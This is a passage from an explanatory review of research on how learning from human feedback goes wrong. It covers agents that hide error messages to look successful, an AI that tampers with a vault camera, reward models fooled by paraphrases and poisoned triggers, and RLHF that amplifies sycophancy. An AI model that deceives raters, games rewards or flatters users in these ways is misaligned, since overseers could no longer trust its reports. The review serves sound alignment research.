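A more suspicious rater can still favor the wrong policy. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers and collect 1 point. A rater who puts p_hide at 90% will think the resulting log is probably a cover-up and value it at −4.4. Openly attempting the CUDA installation is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows what happened. Training therefore selects the open attempt, even though it fails 90% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to their advisor, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

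If the installation sometimes succeeds, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. An attempt that discards error messages always looks better than stopping, because it either visibly succeeds or produces the same log as stopping.

Trust can cause deceptive inflation too. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installation leaves a message only if it fails. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the rater finds it annoying. With a 50% chance of success and an annoyance penalty of 1, a default installation is worth 3 points on average, a detailed one is worth 2.5, and stopping after Python is worth 1. If the rater is 90% sure that no message means NumPy was installed, the agent learns to stop after Python, which looks worth 5.5 to the rater. If the rater is only 10% sure, the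 agent learns to produce the detailed log, which the rater does not want.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.5 shows that every such failure involves at least one of the two problems. Let π* be a policy that is best by the rater's true values but not by J_obs, and let π_obs be one that is best by J_obs but not by the true values. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

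J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J rises. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must go up or underestimation must go down.

The theorem assumes that each trajectory always produces the same observation, that labels are unlimited, and that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. It also assumes a single rater whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and whose beliefs depend only on what they observe. Lang and colleagues argue that the result extends to direct preference optimization. The theorem describes what a failure looks like but does not estimate how often failures occur.

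The polished and plain answers from earlier show both problems. Switching a system from always giving plain answers to always giving polished ones raises its average overestimation error from 0.18 to 0.48 and lowers its average underestimation error from 0.28 to 0.08. Underestimation falls because raters give correct polished answers more credit than correct plain ones. This fits the formal definition of overjustifying, though few people would call it that, since nobody has made any effort to inform the rater.

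If the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J even though the rater sees no more than before. For example, a rater who knew that polished answers were correct 40% of the time would not need to check any particular one. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so what a rater learned about its earlier answers may no longer be true.

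### If the developer knows what the rater believes

Part of the fault lies with the algorithm's assumption that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what the labels would reveal to a developer who knew the belief matrix B exactly. Unlimited labels determine B·G up to a constant, but several return functions may share the same B·G. According to Theorem 5.2, a return function fits all the labels if and only if it equals

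G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the observation. The matrix Γ sums the rewards of individual states to give a trajectory's return, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that such a sum can produce. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes that belong to both sets.

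In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values. An average of 10 could mean that both cases are worth 10, or that a success is worth 0 when the agent keeps error messages and 20 when it discards them. A system that inferred the second pair of values would learn to discard error messages, even with a perfect model of what the rater believes.

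The ambiguity disappears when the two sets have only zero in common, as in the NumPy example. There, a silent log may mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent stopped after Python. Stopping after Python consists of steps that also occur in trajectories with unambiguous logs, so other comparisons determine its value, which is 1. If a rater who is 90% sure of success values the silent log at 5.5, then a silent success must have a value of (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9, which is 6.

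Lang and colleagues tested both algorithms on these examples, giving each the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings. The version that took the rater's beliefs into account chose the best policy in three. It failed in the CUDA example with p_hide at 50%, where the labels are ambiguous in the way just described. The CUDA setting with p_hide at 90% was ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. In separate runs of standard RLHF, the learned behaviour switched at the predicted threshold in the CUDA example and, with four exceptions, in the NumPy example. These results confirm that the algebra describes the algorithm, but they don't show that people form beliefs this way.

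Nobody has an exact belief matrix B for a real person, but Theorem 5.4 shows that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the learned return. However, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form probabilities over whole trajectories in complex environments. They also give an example in which, even with a correct belief model, some return functions that fit the labels lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

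The repair also requires the training system to have access to what the rater could not see. A developer can record every command an agent runs in a terminal, but if the rater cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer is true, no log will contain the missing fact.

### Separating values from mistakes

Behaviour alone cannot separate a rater's beliefs from their values, so developers who can't specify the beliefs in advance can't learn both from behaviour either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function. Even knowing what someone would do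 in every situation would therefore not rule out any reward function.

A rater who keeps choosing polished answers may want correct answers but overrate polish, may want polish and make no mistakes, or may want incorrect answers and tend to choose the opposite of what they want. The last explanation is absurd, but the choices alone do not rule it out. Whatever a system does to serve this rater, some reward function that fits the rater's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

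Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help identify their values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the shortest ones, such as "this person wants to do exactly what they do", add almost nothing to that. A realistic account takes more information because it separates the person's values from their many biases. Reversing both the values and the planner in that account produces the same behaviour and takes hardly any more information. The argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest.

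To get around this, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about people's values or errors, which observation cannot supply. People often call one another irrational and often agree about it, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people already share such assumptions. For the rater who preferred Python code that lost the order of a list, one plausible assumption is that a choice made after seeing the code fail counts for more than one made before, and few people would object to that. The theorem matters more for questions where no such test exists or where people would disagree about what the test shows.

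Paul Christiano makes a related argument about what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. It is easy only in that it removes every limit on data and computation, and Christiano thinks it remains wide open.

His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour can imitate people, including their mistakes, but a system can outperform them only if it knows which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. More accurate prediction does not help, because predicting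 a choice doesn't require deciding whether it was a mistake.

Developers can test a reward model by checking how well it predicts labels held out from training. But if a persuasive wrong answer fooled the rater, the model has to score that answer higher to predict the label correctly, so it could predict every label and still have learned the wrong goal.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

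The AI system may already contain some of the knowledge raters lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a system to report it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense also have predicted the tampering.

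Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it would also answer truthfully in harder ones.

Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports where it is. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. If a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the camera well enough to fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

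If people label every training case correctly, the simulator and the translator fit the data equally well. Only cases that people cannot judge would distinguish them, and the training data doesn't cover those. If people make mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces them. Suppose something misleads the raters in 100 of 10,000 training cases. A perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 9,900 and has a higher loss because it answers the other 100 correctly.

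The argument shows only that training could produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they do not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would find. They also consider it plausible that translation would be the most natural way for a predictor that already has a model of the situation to answer. A simulator needs computation to model how people draw conclusions, but translating an unfamiliar representation into human terms may also need a lot. They suggest that more cameras might help in practice, but they want a method that does not depend on people staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool the sensors. They examine several richer datasets, and several penalties meant to favour honest reporters, and find a possible failure in each.

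### Belief models that need not be exact

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) also interprets labels through the rater's beliefs, but requires less detailed knowledge of those beliefs. If a developer knows that a rater thought the robot hand was holding the ball, the rater's approval is evidence that the rater values grasping. Training can then reward real grasping instead of the pose that looked like it.

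In Lang and Forré's model, raters think in terms of features, such as "holding the ball" or "correct", instead of whole trajectories. Each trajectory has a true strength for each feature, and the rater has a belief about that strength. The trajectory's return is the sum of its true strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values the feature. The rater's judgement is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths. The model also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it. Lang and Forré's example is someone who can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is valid.

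The polished and plain answers show how this could work. Raters believe that the polished answer has a correctness of 0.8 and a polish of 1, and that the plain one has a correctness of 0.6 and a polish of 0. The measured gap of 0.2 then gives

0.2 = 0.2 · (value of correctness) + 1 · (value of polish).

This equation fits both a rater who values correctness at 1 and polish at 0 and one who values correctness at 0 and polish at 0.2, so the labels cannot distinguish "be right" from "look right to me". Comparing two plain answers can separate these intents if one comes with test results that lead raters to believe such answers are correct 95% of the time. If raters prefer it to the ordinary plain answer 85% of the time, the gap is 0.35, which matches the difference in believed correctness. Correctness is therefore worth 1 and polish is worth 0. Applying these values to the true rates puts plain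 answers 0.3 ahead, although most raters chose the polished answer when comparing the two.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. It is enough that the beliefs raters form across all observations span every combination of features that can occur in the environment. The test results helped because they changed raters' beliefs about correctness without changing polish.

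A developer would still need to know the rater's features and beliefs, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify these exactly. Their main result is that the developer's model only has to cover the true one, which means it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, it leads to the same return function as the true model. The developer's features may differ from the rater's, as long as they are connected by a linear translation that is consistent with the rater's beliefs about each observation.

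They propose building such a model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, partly because researchers have found linear maps from the internal states of language models to features that people can interpret. The proposal is theoretical, and covering and completeness may conflict. A model with more features is more likely to cover the rater's, but each added feature is another unknown value that the labels must determine. The model would also have to represent both what is true of an answer and what the rater believes about it. This requires the knowledge of both a direct translator and a human simulator, and a way to tell them apart.

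### What raters believe the system can do

Raters may also be wrong about the system's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a rater who compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff edge, and in the other it takes a longer, safer route. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the trained car will sometimes make mistakes, a rater who prefers the short road may teach it to take a route where a mistake could send it off the cliff, even though both clips show exactly what happened.

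Dandekar and colleagues therefore assume that raters judge each action by how well they expect the system to behave afterwards. The ideal belief is the one whose labels would produce the best trained policy. With unlimited labels that contain no noise and a system capable of perfect behaviour, raters should assume perfect behaviour. For a more limited system, they should judge by the best it can actually achieve. If a rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal estimate by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most

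δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10. The proof assumes labels without noise on single steps, and a policy simple enough to follow every label exactly.

One experiment used simulated raters to test the effect of wrong beliefs about how often an agent moves at random. The agent moved on a small grid containing a goal and two cliff squares, and a fixed share of its moves were random. When none were, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while those who assumed some randomness produced 3.49 or less. When half were, raters with correct beliefs produced −7.36, while those who assumed a share of 10% produced −10.91. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was a true share of 10%, where raters who assumed no randomness produced 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters with correct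 beliefs.

They also ran a study with people, using clips from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. Each then compared 15 pairs of clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Participants who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the participants who had watched no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups. It used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

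The result suggests that a single video can change how people label the same clips. Such small shifts could matter where behaviour depends on a threshold. In the CUDA example, a change in suspicion from 80% to 85% would lead the agent to report failures instead of hiding them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations and regularly showing them how its current version behaves. This is much easier than modelling each rater's beliefs, but it cannot warn raters about errors that the developer has also missed.

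## Reward-model studies: which goal is learned, and how optimisation magnifies it

Most of the theorems above assume unlimited labels. A real reward model learns from a limited set, and many scoring rules can fit that set about equally well. To measure how much these rules differ, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes. One task was to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and another was to pick the better of two replies from an assistant.

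The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they matched the human label on an average of 71.4% of summary pairs and 69.2% of assistant pairs, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to choose the best of 16 new answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

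When a reward model picked the best of sixteen answers, reward models from other pretraining runs gave that answer a significantly lower score, so the models were not just choosing among answers that were about equally good. Models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from other runs did, and this gap persisted in larger models. An answer therefore won partly because of a quirk of one pretraining run that had nothing to do with the labels. As reinforcement learning on the summary task progressed, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the penalty for distance from the base policy was weak. This is the coverage problem, because training had moved the policy towards answers unlike those that raters had compared.

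An obvious fix is to combine several reward models and distrust an answer when they disagree. Each model's rewards for a prompt include an unknown constant, which is harmless when only one model is used, but the median of five models' scores is meaningless if their constants differ. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Combinations of five models did better than single models, and did best when the five came from different pretraining runs.

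Some errors survived because all five reward models made them. Policies trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats, those trained for summary quality became too wordy, and those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short. Disagreement between reward models can reveal a gap in the data that different models fill in different ways, but not a bias that they all learned from the same labels.

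These experiments followed earlier work on overoptimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward from the learned model while its answers stop improving or get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton produced the best-known curves of this effect in 2022 by simulating a "true" reward and a learned stand-in for it. Eisenstein and colleagues summarise the result as showing that enough optimisation of the stand-in makes the true reward start to fall. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both models' scores for the policy rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

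Both experiments measure how far a policy drifts from what the labels reward, not how far the labels are from what people want.

### Cues that happen to predict the label

A reward model can also fail when every label is correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robots. One moves the tip of its arm to a target, one feeds a person with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a person's arm. The simulator's true reward decided every comparison, so no human rater could make a mistake. The reward model for each task learned from 52,326 comparisons, and its input included everything needed to work out the true reward. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

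| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failed policy above the good one, so the fault was not in the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the failed policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

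In the feeding-robot data, nearly all the motions brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the mouth in centimetres, so that a spoon 20 cm in front scores −20 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0. A reward model that uses signed distance, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, gives the same scores everywhere in front of the face. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. Comparisons that included such motions would have ruled out this reward model, but the data contained almost none.

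Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The reaching robot's true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing these inputs drastically improved the robot's performance but only slightly raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that this accuracy poorly predicted the trained policy's performance, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies. They recommend collecting new comparisons during training so that the data cover the policy's new behaviour. Removing irrelevant inputs is practical for a robot with few measurements, but not for text, because nobody can list all of a paragraph's irrelevant features.

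In text, length is the cue usually suspected of misleading reward models. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, built a length cue into the Reddit summary data. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human labels and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could treat its scores as the truth. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Every label still matched the oracle's preference, so only the selection of pairs was misleading.

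Policies performed worst on datasets where the shorter summary usually won, because the oracle itself favoured longer ones. On those datasets, direct preference optimization and Identity Preference Optimization, a variant meant to be more robust, both did worse than methods that first trained an explicit reward model and then trained the policy to match its score differences. The best results there generally came from training five reward models on data with different length biases, then training the policy to do well even by the least favourable of them. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, a single explicit reward model did best.

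Fisch and colleagues could build those five reward models because they had planted the cue and knew to vary length. With real labels, a developer would have to guess what to vary. On assistant data without a planted bias, the five-model method beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, slightly more than the 64.2% for direct preference optimization.

They also identify a flaw in direct preference optimization that does not depend on any misleading cue. Suppose each answer appears in only one labelled pair, and the policy has enough parameters to set every answer's probability separately. The loss keeps falling as the probability of each rejected answer approaches zero, but it does not require the chosen answers to become likely. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving nearly all its probability to answers that appear in no pair. The penalty for distance from the base policy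 slows this but doesn't change the outcome. The assumption of one pair per answer is less artificial than it looks, because many real datasets have only one label per pair.

### Tracing cues in existing reward models

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cues in reward models already in public use. It studied two from the OpenAssistant project, one from before and one from after training on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. The dataset was supposed to teach only two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness; the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the reward when the prompt and the other features stay the same, which the paper calls the feature imprint.

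Training on the labels moved the reward in the intended direction. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, though eloquence was still independently associated with higher reward. A regression can't show that eloquence caused the higher scores, since eloquent answers may also be better in ways that GPT-4 Turbo did not mark. Revel and colleagues came closer to showing a cause by rewriting texts in a more positive tone, which often moved the reward model's rankings further from the human labels.

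Even after training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the human label and the later one did not. Some of the labels that the models disagreed with are probably mistakes, which a good reward model should not reproduce. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the human label, but in only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. However, the language models may instead share a bias that the raters did not have, and agreement between models can't show which explanation is right.

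*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) changes wording to make a reward model reverse its ranking, using paraphrases, stock phrases and hidden triggers planted by poisoning the training data. In one example, a reward model correctly scores 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the signing date of the Declaration of Independence. The ranking flips when the correct answer has an added warning that it may be harmful or misleading and the incorrect one has an added sentence saying it is helpful and safe.

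The paraphrases come from a search that keeps rewriting the most influential words until the ranking changes. This shows that such paraphrases exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary writing. They are still a problem for preference training, because training also searches for wording that scores well.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also traces the reversals to features inside the network. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The altered texts strongly activated a distinct group of these features. Suppressing that group, or learning a correction from the features, substantially reduced the wrong rankings without retraining the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect that reward models disagreed. This method also identifies features that may be responsible for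 the wrong rankings, but it needs examples of the misleading changes to do so.

### From a slight preference to a dominant behaviour

In all these studies, the reward model learned something the labels did not clearly specify. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start instead from labels that favour sycophancy, and work out the effect of training on them. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief at the expense of accuracy, but their main theorem applies to any property of an answer, including being persuasive and wrong.

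Let g be 1 for an answer that has the property and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of such answers. For a policy that maximises reward minus the usual distance penalty, the theorem gives

share under π_β − share under π₀ = Cov( g, exp(βr) ) / Z(x),

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers to prompt x. The proof takes one step. By the formula for π_β, the share after training is the base policy's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z(x). Since Z(x) is the base policy's average of exp(βr), subtracting the original share leaves exactly the covariance over Z(x). Training therefore makes a property more common if and only if the answers that have it tend to have a larger exp(βr).

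If a share p of the base policy's answers have the property, the change can also be written as

p · (1 − p) · ( m₁ − m₀ ) / Z(x),

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among answers with the property and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and disappears when it always answers the same way.

Strong optimisation can turn a modest rater preference for persuasive but wrong answers into a policy that almost always gives them. Suppose that 30% of the base policy's answers are persuasive but wrong, the rest are sound, and raters prefer the wrong ones 60% of the time. With k = 1, the reward gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If all answers of the same kind have the same reward, each unit of β multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5. The share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 39% at β = 1, about 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

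For best-of-N sampling, Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result:

share under best-of-N − share under π₀ = N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) ),

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. This formula assumes that no two answers tie. In the example, all answers of a kind do tie, so it is easier to count directly. The four samples contain at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, which is also about 76%, and any wrong answer beats every sound one. This is the most that best-of-4 could do, since it can't return a wrong answer that it never sampled. If some sound answers scored higher than some wrong ones, the figure would be lower.

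If raters preferred the wrong answers only 51% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise the share of wrong answers from 30% to 34%. Best-of-4 would still raise it to 76%, because it depends on the ranking of the rewards and not on the size of the gap between them.

### Why a majority is the wrong test

It is tempting to conclude that training increases agreement whenever raters usually prefer agreement. The exact condition is different. Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, their measure of bias is

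B(x) = the average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over mixed pairs,

with both answers drawn from the base policy. When raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. At low optimisation pressure exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the sign of this difference decides whether agreement rises or falls.

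Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins, because a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. In the invented cases below, 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user, and k is 1.

| Mixed comparisons | Agreement wins overall | B | Agreeing share after training at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agreeing answer wins 60% of the time | 60% | +0.41 | 39% |
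| One agreeing answer in ten wins 1% of the time, the rest win 60% | 54% | −0.09 | 37% |
| One correction in ten wins 99% of the time, the rest win 40% | 54% | −0.09 | 4% |
| One agreeing answer in ten wins 99% of the time, the rest win 40% | 46% | +0.09 | 82% |

A majority preference for agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for training to increase it. When one correction in ten is outstanding, raters still prefer agreement in most comparisons, but training nearly eliminates it. When one agreeing answer in ten is extremely persuasive, agreement rises from 30% to 82%, even though raters prefer the correction in most comparisons. The extremely persuasive answers grow from 3% of the base policy's output to 77% after training. A developer could not have predicted this from the overall win rate, which favoured honest corrections.

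The case with a few terrible agreeing answers shows that B is a reliable guide only under weak optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a high win rate does not guarantee a positive reward gap. B is negative in this case, and training reduces agreement slightly when β is below about 0.1. At higher pressure, training has already made the terrible answers rare, and the ordinary agreeing answers, which raters like, become more common. Beyond weak pressure, the condition to check is the covariance with exp(βr), which depends mostly on the best-scoring answers of each kind.

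Agreement can also rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. Adapting another of their examples, suppose that half the answers agree and score 1, while the other half are corrections, of which 95% score 0 and 5% score 4. Agreement rises to 56% at β = 0.5 but falls to about 5% at β = 2, so a mild training run would be misleading about the effect of a stronger one.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all, for instance because they pool people who want different things. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which B is +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward still gives corrections the higher average, by 0.07. They also prove that the reward gap must be positive if

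B > ε / ( δ · (1 − δ) ),

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1, an average error of 2 percentage points gives a threshold of 0.22. The 60% preference from the first example passes this, since its B is 0.41. An error of 4 points raises the threshold to 0.44, and the guarantee no longer applies.

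### What public reward models reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice, using trivia and common-misconception questions to which an earlier research team had added a user's opinion. In one version, the user suggests an answer but says they are not sure. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggested that it can. An agreeing answer described how the body supposedly converts muscle into fat, while a correcting answer said that this doesn't happen.

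Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The figure was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, however, the average reward favoured correction.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by that sign and applied best-of-N sampling to a different base policy. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers, so this result was likely, though not certain, because the candidate answers in the two steps came from different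 language models. They also found that the base policy was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning, but this comparison involves a single pair of models and does not isolate the reward gap as the cause.

The figure of 30–40% is rough. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident answers, and reward models may favour those qualities whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues raise this problem, and they did not control for length or for the strength of positive tone. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy badly. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one template the user suggests the correct answer. The even split between agreeing and correcting answers is also artificial. If a base policy would almost never agree with a particular false belief, a reward gap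 on that prompt has little agreement to amplify.

The theorems linking labels to behaviour assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any scoring rule, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions, and the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found could strengthen the predicted drift or reverse it. The covariance formula for training assumes only that training reaches the exact optimum, and it holds for any reward, however the developer obtained it. Best-of-N has its own formula, which is exact whenever there are no ties.

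If raters are the source of the bias, it should matter who labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They did not test this.

### Charging for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They ask for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of RLHF without agreeing more often than the base policy did. They prove that there is exactly one such policy for each prompt, and that the penalty which produces it is

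λ = max( 0, (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) ).

In the example with a 60% preference for wrong answers, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is about 0.4 at any pressure. This penalty exactly cancels the reward gap, so the share of wrong answers stays at 30%. In the case where one agreeing answer in ten is extremely persuasive, the average gap is only 0.09, but the penalty at β = 1 has to be 2.35, so subtracting the average gap would leave most of the problem in place.

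The penalty only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so if the base policy agrees with 30% of them, the corrected policy will too. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of compute and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with a false belief. This holds agreement down on average, though it can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

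The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise agreement during training. This could be a language model acting as judge, a small classifier, or a simple readout of the policy's internal state. But users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Training against the penalty may also teach the policy to agree in ways the detector misses, which would repeat the original problem with a second learned score.

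Applying the penalty also requires knowing whether the user is wrong, because a detector that penalised every agreement would teach the system to contradict users who are right. Developers can build training prompts around beliefs they know to be false, as in the trivia questions, and hope that the system applies what it learns to other questions. When neither the raters nor the developers know the answer to a question, they cannot tell whether to apply the penalty.

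Shapira and colleagues cite some evidence that the general approach works. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own penalty, so their claim that it preserves as much of RLHF's benefit as possible rests on the proof. They leave it to later work to measure whether the smallest sufficient penalty does less damage than a cruder one.

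## Studies of what human raters reward

Training can amplify a preference for persuasive wrong answers only if raters have that preference. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure correctness separately from what raters choose. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did this with crowdworkers from the research platform Prolific. One group scored the quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusals to answer a reasonable request. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and four language models wrote most of them.

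A regression estimated that refusals lowered the quality score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors and details that misrepresented the request lowered it much less. But crowdworkers had marked the errors too, so the analysis covers only errors that a crowdworker can find, and a false statement that both groups believed counts as correct.

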